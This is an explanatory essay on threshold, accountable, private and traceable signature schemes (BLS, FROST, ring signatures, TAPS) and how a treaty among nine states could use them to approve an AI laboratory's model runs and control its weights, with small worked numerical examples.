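The guarantee against framing protects only states that keep their keys secret. A thief who has Canada's secret key can produce signatures that nobody can distinguish from Canada's. A government that regrets an approval can falsely claim that someone stole its key. The treaty could hold each state responsible for its signatures unless the state reported its key stolen before the vote, and could require two officials to unlock each device.

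Replacing the secrets regularly limits what a thief can collect. An intruder who steals one founder's secret every week would have six within six weeks. In an ordinary threshold scheme, the members can prevent this by refreshing their shares, which replaces every share but leaves the public key unchanged. Refreshing is harder in an accountable scheme because the secret ties a signature to a state. With separate signatures, a thief who learns a founder's secret key can sign in its name until the laboratory stops accepting the matching public key. Replacing that public key might be impossible if the chips store it in memory that nobody can modify.

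Boneh and colleagues solve the refresh problem with two layers of keys. The nine founders hold shares of a permanent key. They can refresh these shares, and signatures made with the key don't reveal who signed. At the start of each period, the founders create new accountable keys and certify them with the permanent key. When six founders approve a motion, they sign with the current accountable keys and attach the certificate. The chips store only the permanent public key, and anyone can see which six founders signed.

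Suppose an intruder steals the secrets of six founders over six periods but never has more than one founder's current secret at a time. With the two-layer scheme, the intruder can't produce an approval that names those six. More efficient schemes based directly on Schnorr and BLS signatures offer a weaker guarantee. It covers a signing set only if at least one member never lost a secret in any period, so it would not protect these six founders.

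If a thief steals six secrets within one period, refreshing the secrets afterwards doesn't stop the thief from signing new motions in later periods, because the public key stays the same and the check doesn't depend on the date. The laboratory could have the chips reject certificates from earlier periods, but the chips would need a trustworthy way to determine the current period.

Another weakness is political, because all nine founders have to take part in each refresh and any one of them can block it by staying away. In an ordinary scheme, the members that did take part can later calculate an absent member's new share. An accountable scheme can't allow this, because members able to calculate a state's secret could also frame that state. Boneh and colleagues leave open how to certify new keys when some members are absent. Until someone solves this problem, a treaty could at least require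 founders to attend and let the others report an absence.

### Opening the weights

A signature can record who signed, but decrypted weights are the same file whichever six founders opened them. Chiang, David and colleagues (2024) warn in *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* that share holders can use multiparty computation, a way of calculating jointly with secret inputs, to decrypt a file without anyone else noticing. They propose encryption schemes in which decrypting also produces a proof against the parties that did it.

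A more familiar safeguard is to require a signed authorization first. Each founder's device would release its partial decryption only after checking an accountable signature on a motion to open the weights. Anyone could later see from the signature who had agreed. But governments usually own these devices, and six that agreed to cheat could extract their shares and decrypt the weights without signing anything.

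If the decryption key stays inside the laboratory's chips, founders hold only signing keys and can't secretly decrypt the weights themselves. However, the security of the weights then depends entirely on hardware that might not survive a physical attack. The laboratory could divide the decryption key between the chips and the founders, so that conspirators would need both six founders' shares and a broken chip. This would make secret decryption harder, but if it succeeded, there would still be no record of who took part.

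### Founders that sell their shares

Cryptographers have also looked for ways to identify members that sell their shares. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a buyer who advertises payment for shares and promises that nobody will be able to prove who sold. Sellers process their shares before handing them over, perhaps by encrypting them, and the buyer has a program that recovers the secret from enough processed shares. With Shamir's method, the dealer who created the shares knows all of them and could have produced the same evidence against a seller, so it would not prove in court who sold.

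One traceable secret sharing scheme gives each holder a share with two parts. Only the holder knows the first part, which prevents a dishonest dealer from fabricating evidence. The second part depends on a secret that only the dealer knows, which helps the dealer identify a holder who sells their share. If investigators obtain the buyer's program and the processed shares, a tracing procedure can name a seller and produce evidence that a judge can check. When t shares are needed to act, an extension names at least t − 1 sellers, or at least five under a 6-of-9 threshold.

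The scheme has practical limits for the laboratory. Investigators need an informant, a police seizure or a buyer who is secretly working for them. The scheme doesn't cover sellers who compute the secret together with the buyer in a joint protocol. It also requires a dealer or a joint computation that replaces one. Goyal and colleagues accept that tracing of any kind deters leaks more than it prevents them. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) extends the approach beyond simple thresholds to any rule under which adding members to a sufficient group leaves it sufficient, such as weighted voting.

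Threshold traitor tracing, which Boneh, Partap and Rotem introduced in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, needs less evidence. Here the sellers supply a decoder, a program that decrypts files for the buyer, and the investigators need only a copy they can run. Each founder's key material follows a different pattern. The investigators give the decoder specially malformed files, and whether it can open them indicates which key material it contains, which points to at least one of the sellers.

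A coalition smaller than the threshold can also sell a decoder, which needs decryption shares from other founders to work. Some of these decoders work only with exactly the missing number of shares, and in a large group investigators have almost no chance of finding a combination that works. With nine founders, they can try every combination. If four founders built the decoder under a 6-of-9 threshold, it needs shares from two of the other five, so 10 of the 36 possible pairs would work. The sellers are the four founders that appear in none of these pairs. This assumes that the investigators can produce decryption shares for all nine founders.

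Sellers can avoid tracing by decrypting files for the buyer on request instead of handing over a decoder. Boneh and colleagues argue that a buyer may distrust this service, since the sellers see each file first and can use it themselves. This argument is weaker for model weights, because a buyer who wants to run a model loses little if six governments also have a copy. The sellers can also decrypt the weights once and hand over the file, which leaves no decoder to test. Traitor tracing would therefore mainly catch founders that sold the ability to open future models.

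In the original scheme, a central authority holds the tracing key, and nine governments may not agree on who that authority should be. Canard, Papon and Phan (2025), in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, work on removing that central role. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications*, describe a threshold system in which a tracer can identify the parties that took part in a decryption.

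Identifying only one seller would also be awkward for a treaty body. If six founders had sold a decoder and investigators could name only one, the other five could vote to punish that founder. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) studies how to identify more members of the coalition and proves limits on what tracing can achieve.

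## Hiding which states approved

Members that want their votes to stay secret can use a private threshold signature, which looks the same whichever members signed. Anyone can check that at least six founders approved a motion, but nobody can tell from the signature which ones did. However, each founder still has to send its partial signature to somebody, and that process can reveal who signed.

### Why every signing set gets the same result

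The two-of-three example used a straight line. If five states hold shares and any three can act, the dealer needs a curve with two random coefficients, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². The secret is again 7. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. State 1 receives f(1) = 15. For State 2, f(2) = 33, so it receives the remainder, 16. States 3, 4 and 5 receive 10, 14 and 11.

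As before, the weights depend on which states combine their shares:

- States 1, 2 and 3 use the weights 3, −3 and 1. They get 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 1 × 10 = 7.
- States 3, 4 and 5 use the weights 10, −15 and 6. They get 10 × 10 − 15 × 14 + 6 × 11 = −44, which is 7 more than −51, a multiple of 17. The answer is again 7.

Three points determine the curve, and the curve has only one value at zero, so all ten possible groups of three get 7. Someone who sees only the 7 can't tell which group produced it.

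### Signing without rebuilding the key

A signature scheme can use this sum without anyone calculating the 7. The scheme must use the shares as exponents of a number whose powers repeat every 17 steps, such as 8 when only the remainders after division by 103 are kept. The public key is the remainder of 8⁷, which is 72.

Boldyreva (2003), in *Threshold Signatures, Multisignatures and Blind Signatures Based on the Gap-Diffie-Hellman-Group Signature Scheme*, gave the threshold version of BLS. Each state raises H, the group element for the motion, to the power of its Shamir share. If H is 9, states 1 to 5 would return 14, 23, 76, 13 and 66. The combiner raises each number to the state's weight and multiplies. For states 1, 2 and 3 this is 14³ × 23⁻³ × 76, and for states 3, 4 and 5 it is 76¹⁰ × 13⁻¹⁵ × 66⁶. Both leave 61, which is also what 9⁷ leaves. (These small numbers illustrate the joining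 but not the pairing that checks the result.)

A given key and motion have only one valid BLS signature, so every signing set produces the same one, and no amount of computing power can recover the set from it. Boldyreva's scheme also needs no dealer. Her security result holds when fewer than half the members are dishonest, which allows up to four of the nine founders. A six-of-nine threshold should withstand five dishonest founders, so the laboratory would need a proof that covers that case.

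Schnorr signatures take more coordination. The best-known threshold version is FROST, short for Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify in *RFC 9591*. The document comes from the Internet Research Task Force and is not an official internet standard. FROST takes two rounds:

1. Each signer's device picks two one-time numbers and sends the combiner a commitment to each, which is the public number raised to that power.
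2. The combiner sends every signer the motion and the list of all the signers' commitments. From these, each device calculates the joint value R, the challenge c and its own weight. It returns its one-time numbers plus c × its weight × its share.

The combiner adds the responses to get z and publishes R and z. The second one-time number is a safeguard against forgery: each device multiplies it by a factor that depends on the motion and the whole list, so an attacker can't mix pieces from different sessions. Without that safeguard, and with a challenge of 5, two signing sets might calculate as follows:

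| State | Weight × share | One-time number | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| *Sum* | *7* | *2* | *3* |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| *Sum* | *7* | *2* | *3* |

Both groups publish R = 8², or 64, and z = 3. The signature is valid because 8³ and 64 × 72⁵ leave the same remainder, 100. The one-time numbers in the table were chosen to add up to 2 in both cases so that the signatures match. In practice they are random and R differs each time, but every signing set could have produced any given signature with the same probability. The challenge is a hash of R, the public key and the motion. The accountable scheme also included the signing set in that hash.

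A FROST signature passes the same check as one from a single signer. Some versions produce 64-byte signatures that work with Ed25519, a widely used signature type.

### What the signers and the combiner learn

State 3 multiplies its share by 1 when it signs with states 1 and 2 and by 10 when it signs with states 4 and 5. In FROST each device applies its own weight, so it has to know who else is signing. Sending state 3 only its weight would still reveal the other signers, because each of its six possible pairs of partners in the example gives it a different weight.

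In threshold BLS, the combiner applies the weights after the founders sign, so a founder sends the same partial signature no matter who else approves and never needs to learn who did. This makes BLS the better choice for founders that want to hide their votes from one another.

The combiner learns the signing set in both schemes. FROST can run without a combiner if every signer sends its commitments and responses to every other signer, but then each signer does the combiner's work and learns who signed. A sealed device that deletes its memory after each vote could act as combiner, although the founders would have to trust whoever built it.

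In FROST, the participants can also keep evidence. The list that the combiner sends out determines R, which is half of the published signature, so a founder that saved the list can recalculate R years later and show that it matches. Boneh and Komlo point out more generally that the signers in many private Schnorr schemes can recognise their own signature afterwards from the random numbers they used. Their standard for privacy against signers allows this, because it requires only that the signing keys, even all of them together, don't reveal who made a signature.

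### Records outside the signature

FROST isn't designed to hide who is talking to whom. According to the specification's security notes, on the website of the IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), the signing messages can travel over a public channel as long as nobody can tamper with them or fake the sender. The messages don't help a forger, but they would help an observer learn how a state such as Canada voted. The notes leave the protection of such metadata to a separate communication channel.

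The laboratory could hide approvals from anyone watching the network by having all nine devices send the combiner an encrypted message of the same length at the same time. An approving founder's message would contain its partial signature, and a refusing founder's would contain random filler. This is easy with BLS because each founder sends only one message. With FROST, the devices would have to do this in both rounds, and the combiner would have to send filler to the founders that refused.

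The key ceremony takes place before any vote, but it creates information that can be used to read votes later. If a dealer hands out the shares, the founders receive commitments to the coefficients of the curve so that they can check their shares. In the example these are 8⁷, 8³ and 8⁵, which leave 72, 100 and 14. Anyone who has them can calculate the public counterpart of state 4's share as 72 × 100⁴ × 14¹⁶, which leaves 34, the same as 8¹⁴. Destroying the list of public counterparts therefore achieves little if one founder keeps these three numbers.

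The founders could also draw their share numbers by lot, so that the combiner would see "share 4" instead of "Japan". But the numbers would stay the same for every motion, and after a few motions somebody could probably match share 4's record to Japan's known positions.

An auditor could find traces of the signing set in several places:

| Where | What it reveals | How it would show in an audit |
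|---|---|---|
| Combiner | Which shares it joined | Saved partial signatures or session files |
| Co-signers (FROST only) | Everyone on the list of commitments | A founder's saved list, from which the auditor can recalculate R |
| Network | Who contacted the combiner, and when | Router logs, or a rehearsal in which an observer names the signers from the traffic |
| Key ceremony | Which public counterpart belongs to which state | Ceremony minutes, which turn saved partial signatures into names |
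| State's own device | Which motions it signed | The device's log or signature counter, if the state hands them over |

An audit can prove that a record exists, but finding an empty disk doesn't prove that nobody copied its contents. The founders can rehearse with invented motions and ask a hostile team to work out how each state voted. This would at least show whether the network and the combiner leak under ordinary conditions.

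An auditor who reads FROST's records should also check which version the laboratory runs. The specification advises against a faster variant that does not guarantee that the signers who began the first round are the ones who produced the signature. With that variant, an auditor relying on a log of the first round could identify the wrong states as signers.

### Catching a state that sends a bad share

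A founder that opposes a motion could pretend to approve it and send a wrong response, which in FROST spoils the joined signature. Suppose state 2 in the example returns 9 instead of 7. The responses add up to 5, and the check fails because 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 14 instead of 100. The combiner finds the culprit by testing each response against the state's commitments and the public counterpart of its share. State 2's response should give 72, but 8⁹ leaves 76.

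Cryptographers call this identifiable abort, because the protocol stops but the participants learn who stopped it. It works only if the combiner knows who sent each response and holds the public counterpart of that sender's key share. The same information proves how an honest state voted. If the laboratory hid the senders from the combiner, a single founder could spoil every motion without being identified, even though blocking a motion under a six-of-nine rule should take four founders.

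The conflict between hiding approvals and proving cheating is milder with BLS than with FROST. To prove that state 2 cheated in BLS, the combiner needs to publish only state 2's partial signature. In FROST, checking a response also requires the complete list of commitments, because every response depends on it, so proving that one state cheated reveals which honest founders approved alongside it.

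Extra approvals also help the combiner work around a bad BLS partial signature. If seven founders send partial signatures and one is wrong, the combiner can try all seven groups of six, and only the group without the bad one will work. A FROST response is valid only for the list of signers it was made for, so the combiner has to start a new session if one is wrong. The IETF notes mention ROAST, a wrapper protocol for FROST that can finish despite misbehaving signers.

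To limit how often anyone looks at individual responses, the founders can have the combiner check the joined signature first and test the separate responses only if that check fails. FROST's specification recommends this order because it takes less computation, and it also lets the combiner delete the responses as soon as a motion has passed. It doesn't help detect a founder that stays silent, which FROST leaves to the application.

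### Signing as an unidentified member of a group

Threshold ring signatures can hide which states signed from insiders as well as outsiders. Instead of sharing a key, each founder creates its own key pair, as in the accountable schemes, and the nine public keys form the ring. The signature proves only that at least six different members signed. *Logarithmic-Size (Linkable) Threshold Ring Signatures in the Plain Model* (Haque, Krenn and colleagues) describes ring signers as anonymous to everyone who checks the signature, including the other members.

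*Count Me In!*, by Aranha, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, builds ring signatures from a simple restriction. Suppose Canada wants to sign on behalf of the nine founders without revealing that it signed.

1. The signature must include nine group elements, one for each founder, and they must multiply to a fixed public number whose discrete logarithm nobody knows. Canada can therefore know the logarithms of at most eight of them.
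2. Canada picks the other eight founders' elements as powers it knows. Its own element is then whatever makes the product come out right.
3. For each founder, the signature contains a proof that the signer knows either that founder's secret key or the logarithm of that founder's element. Canada uses the logarithm for the other eight and its secret key for itself.

The nine proofs look alike, so a reader learns that one founder used its key but not which one. For a threshold of six, the elements must lie on a polynomial that leaves at least six of their logarithms unknown, and the signers can make up for the unknown logarithms only by using secret keys.

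Some threshold ring signature schemes reveal the signers to one another, because the signers must run a protocol together and know who is taking part. In other schemes, each signer works alone and anyone can combine the partial signatures, because combining needs no secrets. The combiner then doesn't learn who signed, provided the partial signatures arrive anonymously. If nine foreign ministries connected to one server, its operator could tell which ones had signed unless they used a network that hides where each message came from.

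#### Joining one at a time

Signers can also add themselves to an existing signature. Each founder takes the current signature, adds itself and passes the result on, which raises the number of proven signers by one. A founder needs to receive at most one message and send at most one.

Aranha and colleagues added the ability for anyone, even someone without a key, to enlarge the ring after the first signature. Their example is a whistleblower whose coworkers decide to support the accusation only once it has become public. Their ring signatures are fast enough for practical use, at 0.45 seconds for a ring of 2,048 members. Avitabile, Botta and Fiore continue this work in *Extendable Threshold Ring Signatures with Enhanced Anonymity*.

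Enlarging the ring can reveal that the newcomer signed. If a signature from a ring of Canada, Japan and South Korea is later extended to include Germany and one more signer, most people who saw both versions will guess that Germany signed. Someone who saw only the later version learns nothing extra. The founders can avoid this by starting with all nine keys in the ring. Enlargement would be more useful when an approval has to include countries that join later, and the chips would have to reject any ring the treaty doesn't accept.

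Even with a full ring, anyone who sees each version can tell how many founders have joined so far, which helps a vote buyer.

#### Stopping a state from counting twice

Because ring signatures hide who signed, one founder could make all six if the laboratory accepted any six. Linking tags prevent this. In the scheme from *Post-Quantum Threshold Ring Signature Applications from VOLE-in-the-Head*, by Chiang, Damgård and colleagues, the device calculates a tag from its secret key, the motion and the ring, and proves that it did so correctly. The tag looks random, but the same key always produces the same tag for the same motion, so two partial signatures with the same tag count as one. Tags for different motions have no visible connection, so nobody can use them to connect a founder's votes.

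The scheme also has to stop a founder from finding two secret keys that fit one public key, which would let it make two tags and vote twice. Chiang and colleagues build the keys and tags from AES, a standard encryption method that works on blocks of 128 bits. One block is too short to rule out such pairs at the security level they want, so they use several.

Tags weaken secrecy because anyone who later steals Canada's secret key can recalculate its tag for every past motion and see which ones it approved. A stolen FROST or BLS share doesn't reveal past votes this way, because the finished signatures don't depend on who made them.

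### Sizes and quantum computers

For nine founders, the signatures would be small enough in every scheme. The figure for the ring signatures multiplies the published size of one founder's signature by six:

| Scheme | Size of an approval by six of nine | Designed to withstand quantum computers? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold BLS | 48 bytes on a common curve | No |
| FROST | 64 bytes | No |
| Threshold ML-DSA | 2.4 to 4.6 KB | Yes |
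| Linkable ring signatures from AES | About 59 KB | Yes |

Chiang and colleagues report signatures of 9.84 KB for a ring of eight and 9.91 KB for a ring of 64. With eight members, signing and checking take 12 milliseconds. The older Calamari scheme needs only 5 KB for a ring of eight. Even 59 KB is tiny beside the weights the chips have to load. The harder task would be building a complicated check into hardware that nobody can modify afterwards.

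A private threshold signature that fits an existing standard would be easier to build into a chip. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (August 2026) presents what it describes as the first threshold scheme fully compatible with ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature adopted by the American standards institute NIST. A chip could check the result as it checks any ML-DSA signature. *Threshold Signatures in the Head* (2026) presents a more general method that can be built on AES, among other foundations. It adds as little as 200 bytes per signer, compared with roughly 2 KB for an earlier approach.

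Much of the work on ring signatures aims at larger groups. *Generic construction of threshold ring signatures and lattice-based instantiations* offers a scheme whose signatures grow only with the logarithm of the ring's size, but this hardly matters for nine states. In *LoTRS*, Jagganath, Esgin and colleagues (2026) produce a 52.66 KiB signature for 50 signers and a ring parameter of 100, about 2.3 times smaller than that of the best earlier lattice scheme. However, it hides the signers only within a ring of fixed structure, so it would not be enough for founders that want all 84 possible groups of six to look alike.

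A quantum computer that could forge BLS or FROST approvals still couldn't be used to identify which founders had made an old signature, because any signing set could have produced it. But it might decrypt recorded network traffic if the encryption was also vulnerable. Linkable ring signatures based on discrete logarithms would be more vulnerable, because the computer could derive the founders' secret keys and recompute the tags on old motions.

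### Denials that nobody can check

Suppose the thirty-day run ends in an accident and all nine governments say they refused. At least six of them are lying, but the signature can't show which. Poelstra considered such signatures inappropriate where it may matter legally who signed. His example was a payment held by an escrow agent, where a court might need to know whether the agent had helped move the money.

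Hiding which states approved does the most harm to the founders that refused, because they can't prove that they never used their shares. A founder's device log may contain no signature, but its government owns the device and could have altered the log. Its parliament and the accident's victims would have no better reason to believe it than to believe the other founders.

Boneh and Komlo explain why the combiner's records are a bad way for investigators to trace signatures, even when the combiner logs every signing set in a database. Dishonest signers can collude with the combiner to leave a signature out or delete its entry later, so the records would be least complete for disputed votes.

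A leaked record also doesn't prove which states approved, because a government named in it can claim that six others pooled their shares to frame it.

A founder's later claim that it approved a motion is also hard to check under BLS, because a founder can calculate its partial signature on an old motion at any time. A government that refused could therefore claim credit later for a popular decision. In FROST, a saved list that matches R is better evidence, since it had to exist when the founders signed.

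Linking tags would let a founder prove that it didn't sign. It could publish its own tag for the disputed motion, with a proof that the tag matches its public key, and show that the tag isn't among the six on the approval. But once three founders had done this, everyone would know that the other six had signed. A foreign power could also demand this proof after any vote, and a founder that refused would look as if it had signed.

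If the founders choose a signature that nobody can trace, the treaty could make all nine jointly liable for whatever six of them approve. Victims would have someone to claim from, but a government that voted against the run would have to pay for an accident too. To avoid that, the founders would need a signature that someone can trace after an accident, which requires a tracing key and agreement on who holds it.

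## Hiding the approvers but letting an auditor trace them

In 2022, Boneh and Komlo published a signature scheme of this kind called TAPS, for threshold, accountable and private signature. The public can check that enough founders approved a motion but can't tell which ones, while the holder of a tracing key can identify them. TAPS would work like an accountable signature if the founders published the tracing key, and like a private one if they destroyed it. Until they do either, whoever holds the key can reveal who approved each motion.

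### Five algorithms

TAPS consists of five procedures:

1. Key generation creates a public key, a signing key for each founder, a key for the combiner and the tracing key.
2. Signing takes place on the device of each founder that approves, which returns a partial signature on the motion.
3. Combining turns six partial signatures into one finished signature, using the combiner's key.
4. Verification lets anyone, including a chip, check the finished signature against the public key.
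5. Tracing applies the tracing key to a motion and its signature and returns the signing set, or an error if the signature is invalid.

In the definition, a single procedure creates all the keys. Boneh and Komlo note that the founders, the combiner and the auditor who will hold the tracing key can instead run it jointly, so that each learns only its own secret.

### Encrypting the list of names

Boneh and Komlo give a method that works with any accountable threshold signature. The combiner joins the six partial signatures into an accountable signature, which identifies its signers, and encrypts it so that only the tracing key can open it. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that the encrypted data contains a valid accountable signature on this motion without revealing anything else. The combiner then signs the motion, the encrypted data and the proof with its own key.

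Without the proof, six founders that wanted to avoid blame could encrypt gibberish instead of their names, and nobody would notice until the auditor tried to decrypt it. The chips reject any approval that lacks a valid proof, so even founders that collude with the combiner can't produce an approval that the auditor can't trace.

The combiner's signature protects the votes against misuse of the tracing procedure. Without it, an attacker might slightly alter a published approval and find a pretext to have the altered copy traced, which would reveal who signed the original. The signature lets the auditor refuse to trace anything that the combiner did not produce.

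TAPS also hides the threshold, because a company may not want thieves to know how many keys they need. In the general recipe, the public key therefore contains only a sealed commitment to the founders' keys. A treaty would publish its threshold, and the laboratory would be better off publishing it in the signature scheme too. Anyone could then check that an approval needs six founders, instead of trusting that whoever created the public key sealed the right threshold inside it.

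The general construction requires a lot of computation from the combiner, which must prove a complicated statement with general-purpose tools. Boneh and Komlo therefore built a faster version from Schnorr signatures.

### The Schnorr version

A joint Schnorr signature consists of R, z and the signing set, and anyone can check that g^z = R × (the product of the signers' public keys)^c. The combiner can publish R, because it is a product of random numbers and doesn't reveal who signed. The combiner has to hide z, because anyone who knew it could test all 84 possible groups of six founders and see which one satisfies the equation.

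In the earlier example, which used remainders after division by 23, Canada and Japan's joint signature had R = 12, z = 4 and c = 2. Suppose Germany is the third founder, with secret key 2 and public key 4, and any two founders can approve. The auditor's tracing key is 9, and its public counterpart is 6, the remainder when 2⁹ is divided by 23. The challenge c is a hash of the public key, R and the motion. The hash leaves out the signing set because chips have to calculate c without knowing who signed.

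1. The combiner picks a random number, 6, and publishes two results. The first is 2⁶, which leaves 18. The second is 2⁴ × 6⁶, which leaves 8.
2. The auditor raises 18 to the power of the tracing key, which leaves 12, and divides 8 by 12. The answer is 16, since 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8. This is g^z.
3. The auditor looks for the pair of founders that gives 16 in the signature check.

| Pair | Product of public keys | 12 × the product squared |
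|---|---|---|
| Canada and Japan | 3 | 16 |
| Canada and Germany | 9 | 6 |
| Japan and Germany | 13 | 4 |

Only Canada and Japan fit. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the auditor would run the same test at most 84 times, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

The chips can't run this test, so they need a proof. The combiner assigns each founder a hidden bit, which is 1 if the founder signed and 0 if it did not, and proves four things about the bits and z:

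- R and z form a valid signature for the founders whose bits are 1.
- The encrypted data contains this same z.
- The bits add up to the threshold.
- Every bit is 0 or 1.

The last condition stops a founder from counting itself twice. Without it, Germany could claim a "bit" of 2 for itself and 0 for the others. The total would still be 2, and Germany could pass the other checks with only its own secret.

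The combiner proves the last condition for all the founders at once. It hides each bit b as g^b × h^γ, where h is a public number belonging to that founder and γ is a random number that is the same for every founder. Raising this to the power 1 − b gives g^(b(1 − b)) × h^(γ(1 − b)). If b is 0 or 1, then b(1 − b) is zero and g drops out. The combiner raises each founder's result to a different power, determined by a hash, then multiplies the results and proves that no g is left. If any bit were 2, some g would almost certainly remain.

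For nine founders, a signature contains 13 group elements and 23 exponents, each about 32 bytes, plus the combiner's own 64-byte signature. The total is about 1.2 kB, roughly three times the size of six separate signatures. Boneh and Komlo also offer a version that is about 40 times shorter for large groups, which nine founders don't need.

### What the guarantees cover

Boneh and Komlo define forgery and framing through a single game. The attacker controls as many founders as it likes and holds their signing keys, the combiner's key and the tracing key. It can also ask the other founders to sign motions of its choice. It wins if it produces a valid approval that nobody can trace, or one that traces to a founder outside its control that never signed that motion. Under TAPS, the attacker's chance of winning is negligible. Five founders therefore can't forge an approval, because tracing it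 would name at least six founders, including at least one that never signed.

This guarantee has limits that matter to a treaty:

- The game starts with keys that an honest procedure created. It doesn't cover the rogue-key attack, so founders that make their own keys still have to prove that they know the secrets behind them.
- If eight founders conspire, tracing names six of them and may miss the other two.
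- A founder that signs a motion alongside one group may appear in a signature with another group. Micali and colleagues' stricter definition rules this out.
- The game assumes that the auditor follows the tracing procedure.

A dishonest auditor could frame a founder in the Schnorr version. In the example, the auditor could blame Canada and Germany by announcing a decrypted value of 6, which fits that pair, instead of the true value, 16. The general recipe doesn't have this weakness, because decryption yields a complete accountable signature that anyone can check. With the Schnorr version, the treaty should require the auditor to publish a proof of correct decryption. Standard short proofs of this kind exist, but the tracing procedure doesn't include one.

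Boneh and Komlo define two kinds of privacy. In the test for privacy against the public, the attacker proposes two possible signing sets for each of many motions, sees signatures made either by all the first sets or by all the second, and has to say which sets signed. It fails even if it can have other signatures traced, so opening one approval doesn't weaken the secrecy of the rest. Privacy against signers means the attacker still fails when it holds all nine signing keys. The founders that made a signature may recognise it from the random numbers they used, as in FROST. Boneh and Komlo suggest that the combiner could prevent this by multiplying R by a random number of its own, but they leave the details to later work.

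Neither kind of privacy stops a government from proving its own vote, for instance by letting a buyer watch while its device signs.

### A more dangerous combiner

The combiner learns who signed each motion in TAPS, as in the other schemes, but in TAPS it can also prove who signed. A combiner that keeps z can publish it years later, and anyone can then repeat the auditor's test against the R in the published approval. A government named in a leaked FROST record can claim that six others framed it. A founder identified by a leaked z can't credibly claim this, because framing it would require forging its signature.

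The combiner also gains a veto, because the chips reject a TAPS approval that lacks its signature, whereas anyone can combine BLS signatures. The founders could reduce this danger by installing the combiner's key on several machines in different countries. A thief who copied the key could not forge approvals or frame anyone, but could get past the check that protects against altered copies. Each machine that combined signatures would also learn how some founders voted.

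The combiner can also favour a friendly state when more than six founders approve, because it chooses which of them to leave out of the record. The founders can't guard against this by sending their approvals to one another, as they can with accountable signatures, because that would reveal the votes TAPS is meant to hide. The treaty could require the combiner to choose the six by lot, but nobody could easily check that it had.

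### Who should hold the tracing key

Boneh and Komlo suggest keeping the tracing key in a "safety deposit box" or splitting it among several parties. A single holder could read every vote without anyone knowing, so nine governments would want to split the key.

Splitting the auditor's key into shares works well with the Schnorr version, because the auditor's only secret step in the example was to raise 18 to the power 9. Holders of the shares can each raise 18 to the power of their own share and combine the results, as founders do in threshold BLS. Nobody rebuilds the key, and each opening reveals only one vote.

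If the founders hold the shares themselves, the states that approved a motion may be able to block their own exposure. Suppose six founders approved a run that ended in an accident and the other three refused:

| Founders needed to open a vote | Approving founders that must help the three that refused | Founders needed to block an opening |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
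| 6 | 3 | 4 |

If three founders are enough to open a vote, the founders that refused can always open it. But any three allies could also open any other vote in secret, because threshold decryption leaves no record of who took part. If it takes four or more, the approving founders can keep the vote closed by doing nothing. The treaty can't exclude them from the decision, because nobody knows which states they are until the vote is open, and a state that stepped aside would be admitting that it had approved.

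The founders could avoid the dilemma by splitting the tracing key into two parts that add up to the whole. In the example these might be 4 and 5, because 18⁴ × 18⁵ = 18⁹. Any three of the nine founders could use the first part, and any three of five outside auditors could use the second. The three founders that refused could then start an opening, and the six that approved could not stop it. Neither the auditors nor a group of allies could read votes alone.

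This works less well when more than six founders approve, because fewer than three then have a reason to ask for an opening. If all nine approved a run that harmed people in other countries, seven of them could block an opening. The treaty would have to require founders to use their shares when a court orders it. The scheme also depends on the five auditors, who should not owe their jobs to any founder.

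### Grounds and notice

Tracing is easiest to justify when an approval matches no motion. Boneh and Komlo describe a web server whose key is divided among several machines. If a rogue server starts using the key, tracing its signatures shows which machines the attacker broke into. At the laboratory, tracing would name the founders whose devices someone had used, without exposing a vote, because none took place.

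Opening a vote after an accident reveals how states voted, so the treaty should say in advance how serious the harm must be to allow it. It could set a minimum number of deaths or sum of money, with a court to decide disputed cases. If the ground were something vague like "the interests of the project", a majority could open a vote to punish states that had outvoted it earlier.

Each holder's device should respond only to a signed order that identifies one approval and states the grounds for opening it. The holders should sign with an accountable scheme, so there is a record of who authorized the opening. TAPS does not enforce this procedure, so if enough holders extracted their shares, they could still open votes in secret.

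Advance notice gives founders time to challenge an order to trace the approvers, but it also gives the approving states time to pressure the auditors. Thirty days' notice might be reasonable after an accident, when the evidence will still be there a month later. If theft is suspected, the auditors should trace the approvers immediately, because the thief may still control the devices.

### Opening votes on a fixed date

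The founders could also agree to make every vote public after a set period, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts. They could create a new tracing key each year and publish it, say, five years after the year ends. Anyone could then check the key against its public counterpart and trace that year's approvals without trusting an auditor. Founders that did not sign are still safe, because the guarantee against framing holds even when the attacker has the tracing key.

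The laboratory can't publish a key it is still using, so it needs a new one for each period. For the chips to accept each new public tracing key, the founders would need to certify it with a permanent key, as in the two-layer scheme for replacing stolen keys.

TAPS doesn't enforce the date either. Enough holders acting together can publish a key early, and if too many refuse or lose their shares, the votes stay secret. A low threshold makes it more likely that the votes can be opened on the date, but also that they leak early. The founders could reduce the risk of early leaks by requiring many shares before the date and having the holders release extra shares once it arrives, though a government with something to hide may no longer cooperate by then.

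A scheduled opening would produce an incomplete history, because failed motions have no signature to trace and a founder whose approval the combiner left out would appear to have refused.

### Letting a parliament read one vote

Tracing normally reveals everyone who signed, but a parliament needs to know only how its own government voted. An optional feature of the Schnorr version, which Boneh and Komlo added to speed up tracing in larger groups, might allow this. It gives the auditor a separate secret for each founder's hidden bit, so the auditor can decrypt the bits one by one instead of testing every possible set of signers.

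A laboratory could give each of these secrets to a different holder. A committee of the Canadian parliament could receive the secret for Canada's bit and find out whether Canada was among the six signers of any approved motion, without learning anything about the other eight founders from the signature. The committee wouldn't need the government to hand over its device's log. A 0 might still mean a late approval, though. Boneh and Komlo don't propose this use or prove it secure, so cryptographers would have to check it first.

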